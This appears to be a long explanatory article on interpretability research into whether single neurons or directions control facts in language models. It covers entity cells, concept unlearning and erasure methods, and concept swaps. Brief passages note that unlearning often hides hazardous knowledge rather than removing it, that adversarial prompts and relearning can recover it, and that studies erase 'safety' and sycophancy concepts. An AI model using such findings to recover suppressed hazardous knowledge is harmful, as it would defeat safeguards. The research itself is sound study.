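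### Restoring an entity with one neuron

The injection experiment adds an entity instead of removing one. Yona and colleagues took a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with X. They set the activations at the X to an average over many entities, which gives the model a generic entity. Then they set one neuron, the Obama cell, to a value based on its activity when the name is present.

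Of the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name in place, 69 (63.3 per cent) had a correct answer among the model's five most likely next tokens. Only 2 did with the generic average alone, and 2 with a different entity's cell. Judged entity by entity, 74 of the 131 trustworthy cells passed the injection test on their own, and using the top five neurons raised that only to 75.

This is the best evidence that single neurons can control recall, since the wrong-cell control rules out the possibility that any strong push would have the same effect. The main reservation is how hard the neuron was pushed. Yona and colleagues tried nine settings for each entity and reported the best, and the highest setting moves the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name would. They acknowledge that selecting the best setting can inflate the results. The experiment also doesn't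 test whether the neuron is necessary, since several neurons may each be able to make the model recall Obama.

The neurons appear to respond to an identity, not just to a particular string of letters. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led the search to the same neuron. The search also found a shared neuron for "FBI" and the bureau's full name, and one for "Paris" written in several scripts.

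However, some names on the full list share a neuron. The search returned the same one for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and it passed the suppression test for both. Troy and Helen of Troy also share a neuron, but it passed only for the city. Because the search reads activations at the last token of a name, it may sometimes find a neuron for the final word. Suppressing the Madrid neuron to remove facts about the city would probably also damage facts about the club.

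### Other models

Further training doesn't change the cells much. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the search found the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. Results in other models were much worse.

| Model | Cells passing suppression, of 200 | Of those, passing injection (top five neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) |
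| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) |

An entity passes the injection test if the right answer gets at least 30 per cent of the probability it has with the real name, and clearly more than it gets with no injection or with the wrong cell. OLMo-7B does well by that measure, but suppressing its cells also hurt answers about the control entity, so the damage was not selective. In Qwen3-8B, which is from the same family as the best model, the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues showed London and Paris instead, which separated more cleanly.

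They suggest that differences in the models' training data may explain the results. Whatever the reason, a view of how transformers recall facts should hold across models, and on present evidence, single-neuron control over an entity is common in Qwen2.5-7B but unusual elsewhere. The search looked for one neuron at a time and used only two prompts per entity, so it could have missed entities that other models control through small groups of neurons.

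### Removing a concept from the weights

Another line of work permanently removes vectors from the model's weights to erase whole concepts, such as everything about Harry Potter. Hong, Yu and colleagues built the ConceptVectors benchmark (2024) from the output vectors of MLP neurons in two open models. They projected each vector through the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes, and kept those whose top tokens centred on one concept. To confirm that a vector mattered, they added noise to it and checked that the model got worse at questions about that concept but not at questions about other concepts.

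The benchmark contains hundreds of such vectors and was designed to test unlearning, which means training a model to lose a piece of knowledge. The usual unlearning methods stopped the model from expressing the knowledge but barely changed the vectors, so the knowledge stayed in the weights. Directly damaging the vectors removed more of the knowledge and made the rest harder to extract with adversarial prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, likewise found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

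A neuron's output vector often mixes a concept with other things, so deleting the whole vector can remove those too. PISCES (2025), a method by Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, splits the MLP vectors into interpretable features and removes from the weights only the features that belong to the target concept. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on the target concept fell to as low as 7.7 per cent. PISCES was only modestly better than leading alternatives at making the model forget the concept, but it was up to 31 per cent better at sparing other knowledge and up to 38 per cent better at resisting attempts to teach the concept back.

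Those are best cases, so no single run may have achieved all three. Still, resistance to relearning is a harder test than any in the entity-cell experiments, because a model that had only lost access to a concept should recover it quickly. PISCES supports the idea that researchers can find and remove a concept with some precision, but not that they can switch it off in one place, since the method removes several features spread over many weight vectors.

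### Does each neuron have one job?

A switch for one fact is only useful if it doesn't affect anything else. For years most interpretability researchers thought neurons were a poor choice because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

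In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original examples of neurons whose inputs look unrelated. The most famous, in an image model, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which both have. In a language model, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", so its inputs look unrelated only to someone who doesn't know how they are connected.

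In an audit of Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two poles, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and says the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activity and on what counts as one thing. For instance, the neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump.

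The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It groups each neuron's strong activations by their role in the model's computation. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second use for tornadoes. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95 per cent accuracy when the comparison passages were random text.

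The replies were mixed. An earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata started interpreted only 1.7 per cent of neurons, but the blogger thezvi points out that comparing this figure with 90 per cent is not like-for-like. A closer comparison is with Cammarata's new result for GPT-2 XL, the model used in the earlier project. He now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

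Even if the full 90 per cent figure held, meaning that most neurons do one thing, a fact could still depend on many neurons. Knocking out one neuron might therefore not remove the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) agree with Goodfire that neurons are readable. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread across many neurons but still readable.

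A neuron can have a single function and still be a bad switch for a single fact. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 adds the word "John" both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Reversing the neuron to remove the fact about the Gospel could also damage the fact about the software.

In larger models, a fact may be less likely to have a single place where it can be switched off. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the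 largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, because it has far more of them. These counts are for ordinary text rather than single facts, so they don't rule out that a few neurons control a given fact.

### A handle for an entity is not a handle for a fact

Shone and Dunlap's result and the entity cells are partly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Yona and colleagues looked for a neuron that fires for Obama whatever the prompt asks, not for the place where the model stores his birthplace. They describe such neurons as access points to factual circuits that are themselves distributed. A model could spread Obama's birthplace over dozens of neurons and still depend on one early neuron to recognise him.

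This makes an entity cell too broad a target for knocking out a single fact. Suppressing the Obama cell stops the model from recalling his wife, birthplace and vice president, just as removing the France axis in the toy model affected more than the capital. Facts about Trump survive whether the knockout removes one fact about Obama or several, so a researcher would have to test other facts about Obama to see the damage.

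It is also unclear whether the neuron matters when the question runs in the other direction. Yona and colleagues name the entity in the question, as in "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?". If the question is who the 44th president was, the model has to produce Obama's name without first reading it, and a neuron that recognises the name may play no part in that. The reversal problem seen with ROME could easily apply here too.

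Finding a way to control a single fact requires a different search. Yona and colleagues contrast their method with that of Dai and colleagues, who looked for neurons that respond across paraphrases of the same fact. ROME's key identifies the subject, but the method targets a single fact by tuning the new value to one relation.

In a single case study, Yona and colleagues tried something similar on Obama's marriage. They trained a vector to add at the token for his name so that the model would name a different spouse. The training also penalised changes to six other facts, including his birthplace, his party and his vice president. Even a complete success would show only that a vector built for the purpose can overwrite one fact at the entity's location, not that the model already had a removable component for Obama's marriage.

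## The view that removing one direction does not test necessity

Suppose a researcher removes a direction for France and the model stops answering "Paris". Concluding that the model needs information about France to give that answer assumes that the removal took the information out of the activation. Jiang checked that assumption and found it false in almost every model he trained. The objection also applies if the model keeps answering "Paris", because it may be relying on information that the removal left behind.

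### Training a second probe

Each of Jiang's models does one of three tasks that require keeping track of something that changes as it reads. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, called Dyck, it outputs how many brackets are currently open, up to ten. In the third task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged. Jiang trained five network designs four times on each task, which gives 60 models. The designs were a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two older recurrent networks. Each model had four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers.

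In each model he trained a linear probe to read the tally, removed the probe's direction from the stream, and trained a second probe from scratch on the edited activations. If the removal had deleted the tally, the second probe should have done badly. For the transformer on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal. For Mamba on parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 models, the second probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first's. Both exceptions were Mamba models on parity, and accuracy fell by much in only one.

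A probe that distinguishes eleven bracket depths uses ten independent directions, so removing one may have been too little. But when Jiang removed all the directions that the first probe used, second probes also recovered.

Jiang measures damage as the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model loses. After one direction was removed, the models lost close to a third of that accuracy on brackets, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. On parity and the rearrangement task, they lost between 0 and 4.9 per cent. An appendix to the same paper lists larger single-direction losses on parity, 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, so the size of the contrast between tasks is uncertain.

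### Two copies of the same information

Jiang explains the result with a two-number activation, h = (y, y), where the target y is 1 when the count is odd and −1 when it is even. If the probe happens to read the first number, the knockout removes the direction (1, 0) and leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number.

If the model's later layers read the first number, the model fails even though y is still in the activation. If they read the second, its behavior doesn't change even though it depends completely on y. Neither outcome tests causal necessity, because y was still available in both cases.

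This is a stronger objection to null results than to large drops. If losing one copy of y ruins the model's answers, losing both would presumably ruin them too. That inference assumes the damage came from losing y, but the direction may also carry something else, or the later layers may fail on a combination such as (0, 1), which no ordinary input produces. A large drop that control directions don't reproduce is still good evidence that the model is sensitive to that direction. Jiang accepts this much, and describes the single-direction test as a measure of how fragile the model is to one coordinate.

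### Removing every direction a probe can find

If one direction isn't enough, the researcher can keep going. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that they have no component along any of the probe's weight vectors.
3. Train a new probe on what is left.
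4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

On h = (y, y), INLP removes (1, 0), finds that y is still readable, removes (0, 1) and stops at (0, 0).

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned this into a test of behaviour in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from the final layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Then they had the model predict words from the edited activations. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so its accuracy before the removal was about 94 per cent. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

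| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet removing the direction for that property caused no damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal.

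Elazar and colleagues also tried restoring the lost property by attaching the correct label to each edited activation and retraining the final prediction step. For part of speech, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing labels could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8 per cent. That removal had taken out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and, unsurprisingly, other information with them.

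Jiang ran the same kind of erasure on his own models, and the null results disappeared. On parity and the rearrangement task, removing the whole readable subspace reduced accuracy above chance by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent.

He then fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity. In Pythia-160M, a small transformer, removing the most damaging single probe direction had reduced performance by only 3.6 per cent. Removing up to 256 directions lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while removing random subspaces of equal size lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. Erasing most of the readable tally therefore takes away most of Pythia's performance, though a researcher who had stopped at one direction would have concluded that Pythia hardly uses the tally.

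These losses varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The erasure was also incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs across the parity and bracket tasks reached chance before the limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore calls the losses a lower bound on the loss from full erasure. The comparison is weaker on brackets, because removing 256 random directions from Pythia already produced a loss of 0.418.

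The losses are a lower bound only if all the damage comes from losing the tally, and INLP is known to remove other information too. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet part of speech was still readable above the baseline. The paper's own method removed only 17 dimensions, and a linear probe could then no longer detect part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while the paper's method did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Some of INLP's damage must therefore come from the other information it removes. Random subspaces only partly control for this, because they match the number of directions removed but not the amount of useful information in those directions.

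### The one direction that removes linear information

INLP needs so many steps because probe directions are poor directions to delete. In the two-number example, the average activation is (1, 1) when the count is odd and (−1, −1) when it is even. The difference of means therefore points along (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) as a unit vector. Removing that direction from (y, y) leaves (0, 0), so a single removal deletes both copies.

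*LEACE* gives the general result. If the two classes of a concept, such as odd and even, have the same mean activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Loss is the penalty that the probe is trained to minimise, and the result holds for any convex loss, including the usual ones.

A linear probe gives an activation the score h·w + b, so its average score over a class is the score it gives to the class mean. Under a convex penalty, the average penalty over a set of scores is never smaller than the penalty on their average. So the probe can't do better than a rule that gives every example its class's average score. If the two class means are equal, this rule gives every example the same score, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that the class means must be equal if no linear probe can do better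 than a constant guess.

This makes it possible to say exactly which knockouts work. Let g be the difference between the two class means. A knockout along u changes it to

g' = g − (g·u)u

Removing a direction u leaves a gap between the two class means of √(1 − c²) times its original length, where c is the cosine between u and the difference of means, g. A probe direction with a cosine of 0.8 leaves 60 per cent of the gap. The gap is zero only if u points along g, so the difference of means is the only direction whose removal takes away all the linear information about a two-class concept.

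Probe directions differ from g because probes give the most weight to the least noisy copy. With two exact copies, an ordinary probe would weight both equally, giving the direction (1, 1). If the noise in the second number instead has twice the spread of the noise in the first, the best probe weights are (4, 1), and removing that direction shrinks the gap from (2, 2) to about (−0.35, 1.41), roughly half its original length. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, many more numbers can contain some information about the concept, and a new probe can combine them.

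The method that *LEACE* is named after, least-squares concept erasure, uses both directions. For two classes its formula reduces to

h' = h − [v·(h − m) / (v·g)] g, where v = C⁻¹g

Here m is the average activation and C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector v has the same direction as the weights of a probe fitted by least squares. The method measures the concept along the probe direction, then subtracts the result along the difference of means. An ordinary knockout measures and subtracts along the same direction.

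In the earlier example with the activation (s + n, n), removing the difference of means deleted the concept s along with some harmless noise. Least-squares erasure replaces s with its average and leaves the noise unchanged. It changes the activations the least of all edits that remove the linear information by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant.

The choice of method matters for judging necessity. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, which raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Random removal had no effect. An older method raised the error to 3.24. Both methods delete all the linear information about part of speech, so the difference between them must be collateral damage.

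Jiang's objection therefore applies most strongly to probe directions, the only ones he removed one at a time, and much less to the difference of means. Some behavioural evidence supports the same ranking. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, found that probe directions for gender in GPT-J worked poorly for changing which words the model predicted. He later noted that removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well on data where one of his own methods did not. However, removing the gender direction did not reliably reduce bias on standard tests.

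Removing a commonly used direction such as an SAE decoder vector, a neuron's output vector or a J-lens vector erases all the linear information about the concept only if that direction is parallel to the difference of means.

### One country against the rest

The theorem applies to two classes, but a fact about France belongs to a larger set. Suppose the mean activations for three countries are (3, 0) for France, (0, 1) for Japan and (0, −1) for Italy. The average of Japan and Italy is (0, 0), so the difference between France and that average points along (1, 0). Removing this direction moves France to (0, 0).

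No linear probe can now separate France from the other two combined, but one can still tell France from Japan, since their means are (0, 0) and (0, 1). A later layer that responds to values near the middle could also identify France.

Removing all linear information about which country is present would take two directions here, and up to n − 1 directions for n countries. That edit would also stop a linear reader from telling Italy from Japan, so a researcher who wants to knock out a single fact has to leave some information about France in place.

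### What a linear probe can miss

Information can remain available to a transformer even after perfect linear erasure, because its MLPs are not linear. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from the middle layers of 13 language models, then trained small neural networks to read the concepts back. These nonlinear probes still beat the majority guess by an average of 19 percentage points after least-squares erasure and 15 after INLP. The results depended heavily on the concept. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, and gender was the hardest to remove.

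The *LEACE* theorem also has a gap even for linear probes, because it concerns loss rather than accuracy. Suppose one class has nine activations of 1 and one of −9, while the other class has the same values with the signs reversed. Both means are zero, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. Yet classifying the examples by sign gets 90 per cent of them right.

One of Jiang's models may have kept information that a probe could not read. He erased the tally at the last of four layers in a Mamba model trained on parity. INLP reached chance after removing 23 directions, and a new probe scored 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, yet the model still solved the task as well as before. If only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, the information must have survived in a form that those two steps could use and the probe could not. In another test, a small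 neural network read the tally at most 0.75 points better than a linear probe. But that test used unedited activations at the layers where the tally was already easiest to read, so it doesn't rule out a hidden copy that becomes important after the readable ones are gone.

Erasing nonlinear information completely may be impossible in practice. According to Jiang, earlier work found that blocking one type of nonlinear probe did not block another. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can erase all nonlinear information without damaging the activations, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

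### Damage through a dormant pathway

Besides removing too little, an intervention can appear to work for the wrong reason, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. As *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Jiang and Quirke, 2026) describes their finding, changing a subspace can alter a model's output as though a feature had changed, when the effect runs through a dormant pathway that the model doesn't use for that behaviour.

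An invented activation (a, b) shows how this could happen. The value of a tracks the concept, but no later layer uses it. The value of b is zero on every ordinary prompt, but later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher picks the direction (0.71, 0.71), which tracks the concept because a does. The activation is (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on a contrasting prompt. Swapping in the second prompt's component along this direction turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output changes because b has changed, and the researcher concludes that the model was using the concept.

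A knockout can fail in the same way. Removing the direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also switches on b. The model may then lose the right answer even though it never used the concept in a. A second probe wouldn't expose this error, because it tests only whether the information survived.

One response is to keep the edited activation close to those that ordinary text produces. Avitan and colleagues propose that these natural activations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that edits should move along it. Their method trains a nonlinear probe and computes which small change to an activation would most affect the probe's prediction. It then finds the nearest natural activations and the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the change along those directions. The step can't exceed a set fraction of the distance to these neighbours.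 The method repeats this process many times, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

When they applied the method after least-squares erasure, the leak to a new nonlinear probe fell from 19.1 points to 1.5, with at most one point of damage to a related concept, such as profession when erasing gender. They also compared their strongest version with one that could move activations anywhere. With up to five points of damage allowed, the constrained version left no measurable leak on average in the 38 of 39 settings where it met the limit. The unconstrained version left 10 points and met the limit in only 32. The two versions also set their step size differently, so the manifold constraint may not explain the whole difference.

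In the invented example, staying near natural activations would have kept b at zero. But Avitan and colleagues tested their edits with probes and did not run the rest of the model to see which answers it lost. Their method also changes each activation in a different direction, so it can't show that a concept depends on one particular direction.

### What a damaging removal fails to identify

Even if a removal causes selective damage through the model's normal pathway, the researcher may be wrong about what the removed part carried. Quirke tested this on attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Removing a head deletes everything it adds to the stream, so it is a broader intervention than knocking out one direction. Quirke studied computations such as arithmetic and comparing numbers, and used factual recall only as a control.

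The most instructive case is arithmetic with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. The heads' activations contained readable information about the task. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt reversed 82 per cent of the damage from removing it. Many researchers would take these results as strong evidence that the head provides the information the model uses to select the operation.

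Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. If the head carried the operation, this should have made the answer to the addition problem more likely. The copy raised it by 1.209, but copying from a prompt with the same operation as the target had a slightly larger effect, 1.338. The head carried broad context from the other prompt and nothing specific to addition.

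None of the heads that Quirke tested passed this transfer test cleanly, although the full version covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. The method may partly explain the failures. A similar intervention could supply a known task when the prompt left the task open, raising success from 0.267 to 0.800. But it could not override a prompt that explicitly asked for something else, and the transfer test requires such an override. The study therefore shows that ablating a head can hurt performance even if the head does not cleanly pass the transfer test, but it does not show that these models have no transferable operation.

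Quirke calls a head necessary if removing it reliably damages the behaviour. This is a weaker claim than causal necessity, and it does not identify which information the model lost. Similarly, in a knockout of France, if removing a direction damages the model's answer "Paris", it would be a mistake to assume that the direction represents France, because it might support any prompt with the same wording.

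### From running tallies to stored facts

None of Jiang's models had to recall a fact from training, and the largest had only 410 million parameters. The other erasure experiments targeted grammar and broad attributes such as gender. Belrose and colleagues ask for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech.

Knocking out a direction other than the difference of means leaves linear information behind, whether the concept is an odd count or a country, because the algebra is the same. Only experiments can show how much a language model can do with that information, and the answer could differ for facts. Jiang found the tally spread much more redundantly over 768 numbers than over 128, which suggests that concepts may be even harder to erase from larger models.

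With facts, the answer is also stored in the weights, so later layers may restore "Paris" after a researcher erases it at one layer. A second probe trained only at the edited layer would not detect this self-repair, so the researcher would also have to train probes at later layers.

For a single fact, the test still takes little enough work to run routinely. After removing the direction for France, the researcher can train new linear and nonlinear probes to tell France from other countries on phrasings not used to find the direction. If the probes succeed and the model still answers "Paris", the experiment has not tested whether the model needs information identifying France to give that answer.

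## The view that a concept direction matters for some uses of a fact and not for others

A model may hold the same information in several forms and use different forms for different tasks. Removing one direction could then ruin some answers that depend on the information but not others, and a newly trained probe could still recover the information from the activation. Most of the evidence for this view comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Its tests on facts either swap one concept for another or remove ten directions at a time, so none of them simply removes a single direction.

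### How a swap works

A swap uses the J-lens vectors for two words, v(s) for the concept the model is using and v(t) for its replacement. The two vectors are rarely at right angles, so taking a dot product with each would count whatever they share twice. The researchers instead find the amounts a and b for which a·v(s) + b·v(t) matches the part of the activation h that lies in the plane of the two vectors. Then they exchange the amounts:

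h' = h + (b − a)v(s) + (a − b)v(t)

Suppose v(s) is (1, 0, 0), v(t) is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h is (4.6, 0.8, 5). Then a is 4 and b is 1, and the swap gives (3.4, 3.2, 5). The third number stays the same because the third axis is perpendicular to the plane of v(s) and v(t). Knocking out v(s) would leave (0, 0.8, 5) and so would also delete the 0.6 that came from v(t).

A researcher can predict which new answer a swap should produce, and general damage to the model would rarely produce exactly that answer. In this respect, a successful swap is better evidence than a wrong answer after a knockout. But a swap also adds a rival concept, so its success doesn't show that the model would fail if the original concept were only removed.

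### Two-step questions

Anthropic's researchers first tested facts that the model can reach only through an unstated step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in J-lens readings of the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction at every token, the answer became 6.

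Another example uses a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The swap therefore did more than push the model to say a particular English word.

The researchers then tried 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category. A swap counted as a success if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

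Swapping the intermediate concept (e.g. "spider" for "ant") took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly (e.g. "8" for "6"), which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the vector for "spider" partly overlaps with the one for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also brings in some "6". If that were the reason, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

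In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited reviews, Neel Nanda describes a version of this worry about capitals. The vector for Paris might be roughly the vector for France plus a general "capital city" direction. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could get a general Frenchness from "champagne" and the need for a capital from the rest of the prompt, then add the two without having to identify France first.

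Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely in Claude. But he and two colleagues repeated the test on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found that swapping the answer always did at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects their questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. Countries and capitals, the usual example for a knockout, are therefore rather weak evidence that the model identifies the country as a separate step.

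### One vector, several facts

The researchers next tested whether the model uses one vector for many facts. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, they swapped the France vector for the China vector in the same way each time, at every token across a band of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question and twelve pairs of concepts to swap, which makes 192 trials in total. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of them, or 40 per cent. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101, or 53 per cent.

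Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present. The researchers measured its presence as the cosine between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector in the clean run. Countries had the highest cosines and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. The model may handle small numbers without these vectors, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match.

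Anyone planning a knockout can run the same check, because a surviving answer means little if the vector was barely active in the clean run. If the vector is active, the France result suggests that removing it may also damage the model's recall of other facts about the country.

### Uses that a swap does not reach

The main evidence for the third view comes from eight short passages whose language is obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped Spanish for French and gave the model several tasks that all depend on knowing the language.

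| Task | Clean run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it has a French sentence in it) | Yes | Yes |

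Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap almost every time, while the results on the last two tasks hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the J-lens readings for all the tasks, so a researcher who only read the activations would have concluded that the concept mattered equally for all of them.

This is good evidence that one vector can matter for some uses of a piece of information and not others. However, the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The tokens of the passage still carried their original Spanish signal, and attention could have copied it from there when the model continued the text. Attention could have copied it in the same way when the model named an author, and evidently didn't, so the difference between the tasks is real. It is still unclear whether the model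 never uses the vector to write Spanish or uses it only at tokens the researchers didn't change.

A second experiment covers every token, but it tests a running count rather than a fact. To continue text that has line breaks at a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line. The researchers replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when it was asked for the line's length, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. But when it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before.

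In that last task, number words almost never appeared in the J-lens readings, so the swap had very little to exchange. The unchanged line break shows that the model was keeping its count in some other form, not that it ignores the number vectors when they are active.

Nanda's commentary gives a reason to expect this division. If many parts of a network produce a concept and many others use it, they all need to use the same direction for it, much as programs that exchange data need a shared format. If only one part uses what another produces, the two can use a direction of their own, which a knockout of the shared direction would miss. This is a plausible argument about how training should shape a network, but nobody has yet traced both kinds of direction for a single fact.

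### Removing ten directions at every token

Anthropic's researchers removed many of these vectors at once to find out which abilities depend on them. At each token, in each layer of a chosen band, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's component along each. They excluded the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words in the clean run, so that they wouldn't merely block the answer. Heavier versions of the experiment covered more layers.

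Unlike the single direction in a knockout, the ten directions here change from token to token and layer to layer, and they are not chosen for their connection to a particular fact. The experiment therefore tests how much a task depends on this whole class of vectors, and provides little evidence about any one of them.

At the heaviest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. For most tokens in ordinary text, the model's next-word predictions changed much less. The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks and compared it with the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

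| Result for Sonnet 4.5 after removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no change, even at the heaviest setting | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), picking the odd one out, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | TriviaQA (trivia questions without options), two-step questions, analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

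The other two tasks used the same school maths problems. The removal harmed the model's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers attribute this difference to the written steps replacing intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

The two results for general knowledge, on MMLU and TriviaQA, support different conclusions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, which don't depend on J-lens vectors. The MMLU result fits that description, but TriviaQA is also largely a test of recall, and the model did badly on it.

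One possible reason is the form of the question. MMLU lists the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it, whereas TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer itself. Most of the other results fit this explanation. In all five tasks where performance held up, the answer is either in the prompt or one of a few fixed labels. SQuAD is especially informative because its answers can be several words long, as in TriviaQA, but the model can copy them from the passage. Summarisation fits less well because scores fell even though the content is in the prompt, but a good summary requires more than copying.

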